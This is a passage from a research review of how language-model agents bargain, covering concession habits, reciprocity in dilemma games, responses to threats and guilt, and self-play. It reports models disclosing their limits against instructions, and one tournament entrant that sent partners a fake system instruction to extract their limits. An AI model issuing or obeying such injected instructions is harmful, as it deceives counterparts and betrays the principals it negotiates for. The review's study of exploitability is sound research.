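Every recent model took more than half of the surplus, which doesn't fit well with the idea that language models simply give way. But taking half is fairly easy in this simulator, because most of the partners concede too. Zhang and colleagues calculated the best strategy for an agent that knows the simulator's rules and probabilities but not the partner's hidden type. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 obtained about 76% of that strategy's surplus, and Doubao obtained 57%.

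Surprisingly, the fastest conceder of the three rules did best even when only closed deals counted. This may be because the 1% rule spends most of the talks at prices its partner cannot accept, so any deal it gets is on the partner's terms. The partner's chance of accepting also depends partly on how quickly the agent has conceded and how rigid it has been. A high score on the benchmark therefore shows that an agent concedes well to partners who usually move, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would do against a buyer who never moves from $220.

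In an extension that added business costs, GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, walked away too often, in 66% of the scenarios, and still made a loss on 32.6% of the deals it closed.

When no price suited both sides, 12 of the 13 models never closed a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so about once in 600 episodes. The models therefore almost never accepted a harmful deal just to reach an agreement, which is one of the risks for a conciliatory agent.

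All 13 models captured less from partner families whose words gave real clues to their stance than from matching families whose words gave few. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was clearly different from zero for nine models. Since the words never change the partner's price, the models would have done better to ignore them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to models conceding too much after warm messages and playing erratically under pressure. The loss shrank for all 11 models that they retested with real Amazon product prices, perhaps because a known market price gives a model a firmer reference point.

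The models also bargained in much the same way with every partner. Zhang and colleagues sorted them into five styles, ranging from opening high and holding firm to accepting readily, and no model changed style from one family of partners to another. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probability of each type of partner, calculated from the talks so far, closed only 1% of the gap between its result and the best strategy's.

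### Concession by default

TERMS-Bench shows what models gain from simulated partners but doesn't compare their bargaining style with people's. Qian and colleagues had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then replayed the same starting positions with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents are programs that track the other players' possible valuations and propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

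Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, while the value of every other colour is private and lies between 10 cents and $1. Each player proposes three swaps of chips of one colour for chips of another, and the others accept or decline. A player earns the increase in the value of its own chips.

With three colours, the human groups realised 59% of the largest possible total gain and the GPT-4o groups 62%. Across all versions of the game, the Bayesian groups reached 74–80% and the Gemini groups 42–45%. GPT-4o did about as well as people on this measure, but its offers were different. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, while both language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes as many as five for one. The models also proposed trades that would leave them worse off more often than people did. Offering five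 green chips for one other chip, for example, would give away $2.50 for something worth at most $1.

The total gain does not show this generosity, because whatever the proposer loses goes to the player who accepts, and that player was a copy of the same model. A Bayesian partner would presumably have kept those chips, but Qian and colleagues did not have the models play against Bayesian agents. They did find that GPT-4o agents missed gains even when trading with copies of themselves, because they committed chips to early trades and then lacked them for better trades later.

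Qian and colleagues suggest three causes for the concessions but did not test them. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of helpful responses, may reward smooth conversation. The models got no feedback on results during the game, which may have made them cautious. They may also have learned to avoid unequal outcomes, which would make a generous offer a quick way to reach agreement. Both models date from 2024, and the two newer ones that the researchers tried could not reliably propose valid trades.

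A study of house sales looks at how concessions unfold over time. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, used an earlier experiment in which people bargained over a house. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. They then had four small OpenAI models play both sides of the same sale, 100 times each. To every series of offers they fitted the curve

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

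where *x* is the round and *y* is the offer. The curve is S-shaped, with slow movement, then a burst, then slow movement again. The middle of the curve is at *d*, half of the total movement is *b*, and *a* sets the pace. The burst lasts about 1.32/|*a*| rounds. The fraction of the talks that lies outside the burst is their index of rigidity, which is close to 1 when someone makes all their concessions in a short spell and close to 0 when they give ground steadily.

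Human buyers scored 0.64, which means a burst of about two rounds in negotiations that averaged 5.6 rounds. Buyers played by GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign of over-compliance, but the prices suggest the opposite. People settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint, while the GPT-4.1-mini pairs settled at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. The GPT-4.1-mini buyers conceded steadily, but they had opened so low that their concessions cost them nothing, and the seller gave way. The shape of a concession curve therefore does not show which side got the better price.

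GPT-4o-mini also settled at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500, so in all four cases the seller did worse than human sellers. Sellers played by three of the models often disclosed their limit early, against their instructions. This is plainly conciliatory, but self-play doesn't separate its effect on the price from that of the buyer's firmness. In further tests that varied one or both sides' alternatives and time, GPT-4.1-nano settled at or near $235,000, which left the buyer almost nothing. These models seem to have tended towards the edges of the bargaining zone rather than being uniformly soft.

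In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people play against language models in a strategy game they adapted from the board game Risk. Four players fight for territory, each with a secret objective, and only one can win. They can talk privately and make deals, such as a promise not to attack, but nothing enforces them. In 82 games, one person played against three language models, and in matching games all four players were language models.

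The models, drawn from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families, accepted 67.6% of their deals without making a counteroffer, against 56.3% for people, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Other differences are clearer. The models closed a deal in 94.0% of their negotiations, and people in 83.5% (the paper's introduction gives the human figure as 73.5%). The models promised to send troops to help an opponent in more than one in three deals, and people in about one in 16.

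Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted deals most readily, taking 79.8% of its deals without a counteroffer. It won 44.6% of its games, about as often as the human players (41.5%), while the mixed group of models won 22.0%. Players give up little by accepting a deal in a game where promises are not binding, so a high acceptance rate does not necessarily mean a player is weak.

O'Neill and colleagues then prompted a model to push for deals in its own favour. The share of deals it accepted outright fell from 68.5% to 51.5%, and its win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. Its agreement rate hardly changed, at about 95%, so the opposing models usually still made some sort of deal with it. This is the most direct evidence that the model's default manner gets it worse deals than it could have had.

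### Reciprocity

A model that yields readily is in less danger if it stops yielding to partners who exploit it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, looked for this in 25 models playing 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt stated the number of rounds, and partners included fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and always defecting. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6).

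Affonso sorts the models by their two conditional rates. The last two columns below apply Axelrod's payoffs to those rates. If a partner always cooperates and the model cooperates at rate *r*, the partner averages 3*r* a round. If the partner always defects and the model cooperates at rate *q*, the partner averages 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*.

| Model | Affonso's type | After cooperation | After defection | A constant cooperator earns | A constant defector earns |
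|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strict reciprocator | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | Strict reciprocator | 72.2% | 1.5% | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Grudge-holder | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Unconditional defector | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.32 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Unconditional defector | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Anti-reciprocator | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |

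Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model in the set, is not easy to exploit by plain defection, which earns a partner 1.18 a round when cooperation would earn 2.78. A partner playing Llama 3.3 70B has the opposite incentive and earns over four times as much by defecting. These payoffs are illustrative, because Affonso pooled the rates over several games. The boundary between the first two types is also loose, because GPT-4.1 forgives about as rarely as the grudge-holders do. The newest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played each combination of game and partner only once.

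The two conditional rates do not show what happens in the last round, when nobody can punish a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round of ten, so a partner who knew this could safely defect then. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and stayed above 54% until the ninth, but it defected in every tenth round, so a partner who did not expect this would lose the last round.

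A constant defector is a crude test, though. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used the extortionate strategies of Press and Dyson. Its strong extorter enforces the factor of 3 described earlier, but with cooperation probabilities of 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0 in place of 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0. Its strong generous partner instead takes the larger loss. When the two scores fall short of 3, its shortfall is three times the other player's. Mild versions of both use a factor of 1.5. Five small open models played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of the four strategies.

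Jung and colleagues report two differences for each model. The first is the model's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extorters. The second is its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after it cooperated and the partner defected. Tit-for-tat would score 1 on the second.

| Model | Kind | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
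| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

(Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The instruction-tuned models here answer more directly.)

Llama-3.1-8B cooperated more with extorters than with generous partners, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call the general pattern in the two instruction-tuned models passive compliance. An agent can score near zero in the first column without playing badly, because full cooperation is the best reply to both a fixed extorter and a fixed generous partner. An agent that maximised its own score would therefore cooperate fully with both and get exactly zero in both columns. Llama's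 negative scores do not fit that explanation, since a payoff maximiser has no reason to cooperate more after a betrayal. They do fit Affonso's result for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which is some evidence of a trait in that family of models, though neither study finds the cause.

The reasoning models failed differently. Against extorters, their games ended mostly in mutual defection, with about 1 point a round for each side. Refusing to give in could not earn them more here because the extorters' strategies were fixed. Qwen3-8B's written reasoning also shows that it often did not consider punishment. It estimated the chance *p* that its partner would cooperate, compared the expected payoffs of 3*p* for cooperating and 4*p* + 1 for defecting, and defected because the second is always larger. This calculation is correct for a single round but ignores how defecting affects later rounds.

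Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous partners and with extorters rose from 0.53 to 0.80, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. Llama-3.1-8B's gap moved only from −0.12 to −0.10. So Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model, could already reciprocate but needed a prompt to do so, while the reminder was not enough for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

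### Soft bargainers and selfish players

These results only partly support the idea that language models are conciliatory when they negotiate and selfish when they play matrix games. GPT-5 Nano defects almost every time in Affonso's cooperation games, and recent models also defect in the one-shot dilemmas of the CoopEval benchmark. But in Affonso's three negotiation games, the shares models demanded for themselves clustered between 32% and 51%, regardless of how often they cooperated in the cooperation games.

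Not all models play selfishly. Frontier Claude models cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's games, compared with the 37% he cites for people in one-shot dilemmas. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. In a small study by Gao and Raffo (2026), *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, most of the five small open models tested cooperated more than people did, even when the partner kept changing. Defection in dilemmas varies by model and generation, so it is not evidence that models in general have stopped being accommodating.

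Conversation may explain less of the other half than it seems to. Shah and colleagues ran their house sale both in free text and with bare numerical offers, and each model's median prices in the two formats differed by at most $500. Conversation cannot be the main cause of a concession that also appears without it. The cue penalty in TERMS-Bench shows that words matter, but only by a few points of surplus.

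A better explanation for the contrast may be that a dilemma has a textbook answer and a price negotiation does not. A model that recognises the payoff table can calculate that defection wins the round, as Qwen3-8B did. A model acting as a seller cannot calculate in the same way whether to hold at $260, so habits from general tuning can influence its choice more.

Caution would also produce both behaviours, though a fixed habit better fits the prices two small models reached in the house sale. Defecting guarantees at least 1 point, while cooperating risks 0, and accepting a modest offer avoids the risk of no deal. Affonso's data are consistent with caution, since 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking drawn from four games, two of which are versions of chicken, where the safe move is to yield. But a cautious seller should hold out for more when she has a good alternative,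 because she then loses less if the deal fails. In the house sale, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 whether its seller was in a strong position or a weak one, and o4-mini got a higher price for a weak seller than for a strong one.

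## Hardball negotiators and emotional pressure

Hardball negotiators deliberately pressure the other side, and conciliatory agents make concessions even without pressure. The usual hardball tactics are opening with an extreme demand, refusing to concede, threatening to leave, and making the other side feel guilty. There is evidence that each tactic influences language models, but it is stronger for some than for others.

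### Extreme opening offers

People who hear a number before making an estimate tend to guess closer to it, even when the number is irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose the bicycle seller opens at $340 and usually settles halfway between the two opening offers. The buyer pays $275 if he opens at $210 but $230 if he opens at $120, so the lower offer saves him $45.

Some of this influence is reasonable, because a low opening offer can be a sign that the buyer's limit is low. The agent goes wrong when it gives the offer more weight than that information justifies. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested agents in bargains over several attributes that the two sides valued differently. Agents given information about their partner's preferences modelled those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did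 not reliably get better deals. The final agreements depended largely on the opening offers, and much less on how much each side valued each attribute.

Cosentino and colleagues traced this to individual turns, in which the agents often gave the partner something it valued without asking for something they valued themselves. The researchers then required the agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

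*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) also reports anchoring in older models, from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2, which it tested on a platform called *NegotiationArena*. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) instructed seller agents to anchor on purpose in price negotiations and found that models respond to it much as people do.

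### A teammate who pushes

The best evidence on the other tactics comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on eight aspects of teamwork, with 30 tasks per aspect. One aspect is handling conflict, and many of its tasks come from records of real negotiations between people. In a typical task, two groups going on a camping trip divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. A package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points to a group, depending on the group's priorities. The model leads one group, and its goal is the highest combined total for both groups.

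Each task has three versions. In one, the model works alone and sees what both sides need. In another, it has to reach a deal with an ordinary teammate. In the third, the teammate pushes for the split it wants, uses guilt and threatens to leave. The researchers wrote the teammate's lines in advance for both team versions. Language-model judges label each message from the tested model, for example as an objection or an acceptance, and the label determines the teammate's next line.

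The table gives results for the five models that Wu and colleagues call frontier models: Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

| Version | Reached the best split | Accepted the teammate's weaker offer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with both sides' needs in view | 100% | – |
| With an ordinary teammate | 84% | 6% |
| With a teammate who pushes, adds guilt and threatens to leave | 14% | 81% |

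Having to negotiate at all accounts for the drop from 100% to 84%, and the pressure accounts for the drop from 84% to 14%. Lack of ability does not explain the failures, because the researchers score a model only on tasks it can solve alone. The models also asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of the runs under pressure, so they were not ignoring it.

Individual models differed a great deal. In the next table, "held firm" means the model did not give in but also did not reach the best split. The last column includes only runs that ended in a deal.

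| Model | Best split | Held firm | Gave in | No deal | Share of best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28% | 4% | 68% | 2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 6% | 81% | 0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 4% | 90% | 2% | 94.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 41% | 8% | 51% | 4% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22% | 35% | 43% | 25% | 95.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30% | 46% | 24% | 17% | 89.8% |

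Giving in lowered the joint result only slightly. Across all 18 models, deals made after giving in reached 93% of the best possible total. Deals made by models that held firm without finding the best split reached 90%, and about a quarter of those runs ended with no deal. By points alone, then, giving in looks slightly better than holding firm in this way. Wu and colleagues nevertheless score giving in as 0, holding firm as 0.5 and the best split as 1, because they want to know whether a model gives in to pressure. A company that cared only about the total could reasonably score the runs differently.

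The loss is small partly because the pushy teammate is scripted to always ask for a deal close to the best total. A partner free to choose its own demands could ask for much more, and a trained exploiter would look for the most the model would accept.

### Refusing to move

The script combines several tactics, so the overall results cannot show which of them had an effect. Individual transcripts give some indication. In one camping task, Gemini 4 Argon ran at its default setting and at a higher one, where it reasoned more before answering. At the default setting, it asked about the other group's priorities, proposed the best split, worth 42 points, and stood by it when the other lead threatened to leave. It succeeded in all three runs.

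At the higher setting, the model guessed the priorities instead of asking. When the other lead flatly refused and would not explain, the model apologised and accepted his opening demand, worth 37 points in total. It also gave in at once in the other two runs. In the run that Wu and colleagues print, it gave in to a plain refusal, before any threat or appeal to guilt.

But the points in this case are odd. The next table shows what each group would get in three of the published transcripts, calculated from the two groups' priorities. The best split in the third row is the correction GPT-6 Astra suggested.

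| Model | Split it accepted (own group, other group) | Total | Best split (own group, other group) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14, 23 | 37 | 15, 24 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, higher setting | 20, 17 | 37 | 15, 27 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18, 22 | 40 | 23, 19 | 42 |

When Gemini 4 Argon gave in, its own group got 5 points more than under the best split, and the partner who had insisted got less. The conflict score therefore measures whether a model abandons a better joint plan under pressure, not whether its share of the surplus falls. Only Astra's case looks like ordinary exploitation, where the partner gains at the model's expense.

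### Threatening to leave

Claude Opus 5.5 faced a lead who claimed most of the supplies for a sick grandfather. Opus asked what each side needed and proposed the 39-point split. The lead then threatened to walk away, leaving both groups with 5 points, unless Opus changed its offer. Opus pointed out that its own proposal gave his group 24 points, but in the same message agreed to his split, which gave his group 23. The threat made little sense for a partner who cared about points, because walking away would have given his group 5 points instead of 24. He was scripted to accept the 39-point split if Opus repeated it.

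Opus could not know that. If the lead would really leave with probability *q*, repeating the proposal had an expected total of 39(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, while giving in guaranteed 37. Repeating it was better only if *q* was below 2/29, or about 7%. For GPT-6 Astra, the totals were 42 for holding out, 40 for giving in and 10 for no deal, so the threshold was about 6%. A model therefore had good reason to yield even if it thought the threats were probably bluffs. Astra's stated reason for accepting was that 40 points was far better than 10.

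This calculation covers a single threat and leaves out how yielding affects later ones. Astra gave in to the same threat in all three runs at the default setting and all three at the higher one. A partner who had met it before would know that threatening to leave works and would have no reason to stop. Qwen3-8B's reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma also left out how its choice would affect its partner's later behavior.

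Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra faced the same threat as Astra and refused every time. It valued the partner's offer at 33 points and its own split at 39, when they were worth 40 and 42. The partner accepted the model's split, so the model reached the best total despite its arithmetic errors. That split gave the model's group 27 points and the partner's group 15, so a split with the best total for the team can still be a hard bargain for one side.

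### Guilt and pleading

There is less evidence that guilt and pleading work on their own. In the camping task, Claude Opus 5.5 responded to the appeal about the grandfather's arthritis by asking about priorities, and gave way only after the threat. This suggests the threat mattered more, but it is one transcript, and the lead combined the threat with a complaint that he had given up several packages while Opus had not moved.

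Older models did respond to pleading. In *NegotiationArena*, an agent could significantly improve its payout by pretending to be desperate or by using insults. The models tested are now more than two years old, so these results don't show how current models react, but the cue penalty in TERMS-Bench suggests that recent models respond similarly.

### Better teammates yield more

Stronger models may not handle pressure better. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) calls it naive to expect greater ability to lead models to stable, rational play, and warns that biases combined with large gaps in ability will create conditions for predatory dealing. Wu and colleagues found that more capable models did worse on only one of eight aspects of teamwork, conflict. Across 17 models, the correlation between the conflict score and a public index of general capability was −0.34, while the correlations for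 the other seven aspects ranged from 0.75 to 0.95.

A correlation of −0.34 in so small a group is weak, and it mixes two patterns. Models that did better on the other seven aspects asked about the teammate's needs more often (*r* = 0.81) but also gave in more often (*r* = 0.53), and were no more or less likely to reach the best split. Weaker models got their conflict points mainly by holding firm without finding the best split, which open-weight models did in 28% of runs and frontier models in 5%.

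Comparing each model with itself gives stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues ran six models at both the default and a higher reasoning setting. All six scored lower on conflict at the higher setting, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave in 96% of the time, up from 90%. The same models' emotional intelligence scores rose by 6.9 points on average. Wu and colleagues suggest that more reasoning makes models more attentive to teammates, which helps when a teammate needs something and hurts when a teammate is pushing for a worse deal. Another explanation is that a model that reasons more carefully about a single threat may be more likely to calculate that yielding is the safe choice.

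This pattern occurs only under pressure. With an ordinary teammate, stronger models gave in less often than weaker ones (*r* = −0.61). The models that gave in had usually detected a problem, since they had pushed back at least once in 86% of those runs.

People did not do well in these negotiations either. Wu and colleagues could look up the original human pair's deal for 13 of the tasks, and only one pair had reached the best joint total. The frontier models reached it in 24% of runs on those tasks. The comparison favours the models, though, because they knew that the joint total was the goal, while the people were bargaining for their own points.

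### Agreeable agents and single-issue bargains

An early experiment, *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (Noh and Chang, 2024), gave copies of GPT-4 Turbo one of ten personalities. Each personality was high or low on one of five standard traits, including agreeableness, and negotiated with every other. Each agent's prompt named its trait and listed words describing it, such as "imaginative" and "prefers variety" for high openness. In the single-issue game, two agents divided $100. In the multi-issue game, they divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes, which one player valued at $1, $2 and $3 each and the other at $3, $2 and $1. If they had no deal after six rounds, both got nothing.

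In single-issue bargaining, highly agreeable agents were the most exploitable and did not come out ahead of any opponent. Against them, agents low in agreeableness got $67 of the $100 when they made the first offer and $59 when they responded. These figures count only games that ended in a deal. Disagreeable agents failed to reach a deal more often, so the most agreeable personalities had the highest average payoffs when failed talks counted as zero.

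With several issues, the two agents' results were much more even. If the players split every item equally, each gets $30. If each takes all ten of its favourite item and they share the bananas, each gets $40. An agreeable agent can therefore trade away its least valued items for something it wants and lose little, while an agent that tries to win every item gains less from being tough. The players also reached agreement more often, in 89.0% of games compared with 64.3%. Noh and Chang created the advantage of trading by giving the players opposite preferences, and they expect exploitation to return if both sides want the same things.

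Later work supports part of this account. The camping tasks also have several issues to negotiate, and yielding did little harm there. But newer models still gave in, so having more issues seems to limit the harm from yielding without stopping models from doing it. Cosentino and colleagues add that models can identify which trades would help both sides and still fail to make them.

### One greedy member in a group

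In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues studied what happens when only one party in a group is uncooperative. Six agents, all played by GPT-4, negotiated over a building project with five issues, such as the government grant and environmental protection. Each party had secret scores for every option and a minimum total it would accept. Of 720 possible deals, about 55 met the minimums of at least five parties, including the company leading the project and the ministry funding it.

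Abdelnabi and colleagues told all six parties to compromise in the baseline. In other versions, they told one or two parties to maximise their own score, or told one to sabotage the talks. They ran each experiment 20 times.

| Group | Games with a successful deal |
|---|---|
| All six compromise | 81% |
| Two of the parties that benefit from the project are greedy | 65% |
| One saboteur, who chooses its own target | 63% |
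| One saboteur, with an assigned target | 58% |
| One party that wants limits on the project is greedy | 57% |
| The leading company is greedy | 27% |

Greedy agents sometimes benefited from their demands, and in one game the group settled on the deal that gave the greedy agent its highest possible score. In other games, concessions to a greedy agent prevented a deal, which can happen when a party concedes so much that it falls below its own minimum. In one of these games, the leading company accepted the most expensive environmental option to accommodate the others and proposed terms worth 49 points to itself, although its minimum was 55. In its private reasoning, it began to treat 49 as its minimum.

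The agents coped better with open sabotage. Abdelnabi and colleagues observed that compromising agents often noticed when a party's proposals went against the majority, and sided with the majority. Attacks on a single target worked better, especially when the saboteur's preferences matched those of the company and the ministry.

The models in TERMS-Bench almost never accepted a deal when no price suited both sides, so models now seem to concede past a stated limit less often, at least when bargaining over a single price. In the camping tasks, however, a model can still identify a better deal, argue for it and then give it up.

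### Comparing agents with an equilibrium

All these results depend on the partner the researchers chose. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares models' results with a benchmark that depends less on that choice, the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The researchers built auctions, markets and public goods games in which they could calculate this equilibrium, and also had the models play rational and adversarial opponents. Across several settings, the models systematically departed from equilibrium. They conceded too much, gave way to anchoring and strategic pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

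Suppose four players in a public goods game have $10 each, and every dollar they put into a common pot is doubled and shared equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it, so in equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone keeps $10. If one agent contributes everything and the others contribute nothing, the agent ends up with $5 and each of the others with $15. The agent's generosity is exploitable in the sense that it leaves the agent with $5 less than it would have in equilibrium, while the others gain.

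But if all four contribute everything, each ends up with $20. An agent that contributes as long as the others do also departs from the one-shot equilibrium, which would be sensible in a repeated game. Distance from equilibrium therefore does not distinguish a soft agent from a reciprocating one, so the games against adversarial opponents are better evidence of exploitability.

In Noh and Chang's six-round game over $100, the responder makes the last offer and a purely rational opponent would accept $1, so the equilibrium split is $99 to $1 in the responder's favor. In the multi-issue version, agents rejected the last offer in 64 of the 130 games that reached the final round. Those refusals were mistakes by the equilibrium standard, even though refusing can deter low offers.

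### Warm manner, firm terms

Ruthless agents did not dominate the largest tournament so far, although pressure can work well on language models. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a lease between landlord and tenant, and a job offer. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the 2026 version in *PNAS* covers more than 180,000.

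Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, defined as acting friendly, sympathetic or sociable and showing empathy and nonjudgmental understanding of the other side's needs. They estimated the effects of warmth and dominance together. Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in every type of negotiation, and they earned more points for themselves in negotiations with several issues. Their partners also rated the experience more highly. But when agents reached a deal, warm ones claimed less of the value and dominant ones claimed more.

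According to a press release from GlobeNewswire (2026), an agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, then use everything it had learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It reached deals, claimed value and left its partners satisfied.

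Warmth describes how an agent speaks and softness describes what it accepts, so a prompt can set the two separately, as the prompt for "Therapist 2.0" did. The bicycle seller can tell the buyer that she understands his budget, thank him for coming and still refuse to go below $270. She can also be curt and sell the bicycle for $220.

The preprint's comparison of closed deals cannot distinguish between two explanations for the lower claims of warm agents. A prompt that asks for empathy may also lead the model to concede. Or warm agents could concede no more than cold ones but also close less profitable deals that cold agents lose. Suppose a cold agent closes 50 deals out of 100 and gains $40 from each, for a total of $2,000. A warm agent closes the same 50 on the same terms, and also closes 30 with stubborn partners, gaining $20 from each. It earns $2,600 in total, but its average per deal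 falls to $32.50.

Holding firm on price also does not protect an agent that reveals its limit. One successful entrant, "Inject+Voss", tried to learn its partners' limits without pressure by sending them a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked them to list their opening, middle and final offers and promised that the answers would stay hidden.

The tournament's finding about ruthlessness may not carry over to current models, because it depends on partners walking away. Vaccaro and colleagues told every agent that it could walk away, and GPT-4o-mini also failed to close nearly half of the feasible deals in TERMS-Bench. The frontier models in the teammate study, whose goal was a joint total, ended without a deal in only 1% of the runs under pressure. Far fewer partners like these would probably have walked away from "The Art of the Deal".

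## Copies of the same agent and other model families

All the agents in the prompt tournament ran on the same model, so none of them bargained with a model from another family. Many tests are narrower still and use self-play, in which an agent bargains with a copy of itself. Self-play takes few resources and gives neither side an advantage in ability, but a good result may depend on habits that only a copy shares.

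### What copies share

Suppose the bicycle seller sends an agent that always proposes to split the difference between the two latest offers, and accepts that split if the other side proposes it first. It opens at $340. If the buyer's agent is a copy and opens at $210, they settle at $275 at once. A buyer who answers every proposal by repeating $210 brings the seller's offer down to $275, then $242.50, then $226.25. The agent looks quick and even-handed in self-play only because the buyer follows the same rule.

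Copies are also likely to open at similar prices and to have the same idea of a fair split, whereas two agents with different ideas of fairness can fail to agree at all. In a symmetric game, two copies each average half of what they earn together, however readily they concede. Self-play can therefore show how much of the possible gain a model wastes, but not how much a different partner would take from it. Some training methods add past versions of the agent as partners, but these are still closely related to the current one.

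### How one mistake spreads between copies

Copies can also do worse with each other than with a different partner. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) shows this with small programs, not language models, that play the iterated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Each intended move has a fixed chance of flipping, so a player that means to cooperate sometimes defects by accident. A player that sees a defection has to judge whether its partner meant it.

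The agent in these experiments estimates the probability *p* that its partner intends to cooperate after a round in which both cooperated. Each move has a probability ε of flipping by error. The partner therefore defects by accident with probability ε*p* and deliberately with probability (1 − ε)(1 − *p*). An accident is the more likely explanation when ε*p* > (1 − ε)(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − ε. With a 10% error rate, the agent should forgive a single defection only if *p* is above 90%.

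The table shows the agent's results from playing a copy of itself for 5,000 rounds, averaged over 30 runs. The third and last columns are calculated from ε and *p*.

| Chance that a move flips | Estimate *p* after 500 rounds | Chance that a defection was an accident | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Same, if both always tried to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 52% | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 91% | 52% | 60% | 81% |
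| 15% | 76% | 36% | 25% | 72% |

The collapse at 15% starts when one agent concludes that its partner's slip was probably deliberate and defects in response. The copy correctly concludes that this defection was deliberate and retaliates. Each agent adds the other's defections to its record, which lowers *p* and makes the next slip harder to forgive. The estimates are lower still after any round in which somebody defected, so the pair struggles to return to cooperation.

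More accurate inference would not have prevented this. The agents plan five rounds ahead and weigh several moves together. At all three error rates, they could tolerate two defections in five rounds and still tell a clumsy cooperator from a hostile player at least about 97% of the time. But at a 15% error rate, the chance that a partner would intend to cooperate in all five rounds had fallen to about 26%, so the agents were usually right to be suspicious. A simpler agent that took every move at face value declined more gradually and outscored the more careful one at that error rate.

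Copies of the same agent cooperated more when they learned more slowly. In tuning runs with a 5% error rate, copies that revised their records every five rounds cooperated with each other in 16% of rounds, while copies that revised them every 50 rounds cooperated in 82%.

Tit-for-tat dampens the spiral because it responds only to the last move and ignores earlier defections. With a 10% error rate, the agent and tit-for-tat cooperated in about 70% of rounds, compared with 60% for two copies of the agent. In the tuning runs at a 20% error rate, the agent averaged 2.28 points a round against tit-for-tat and 1.89 against a copy.

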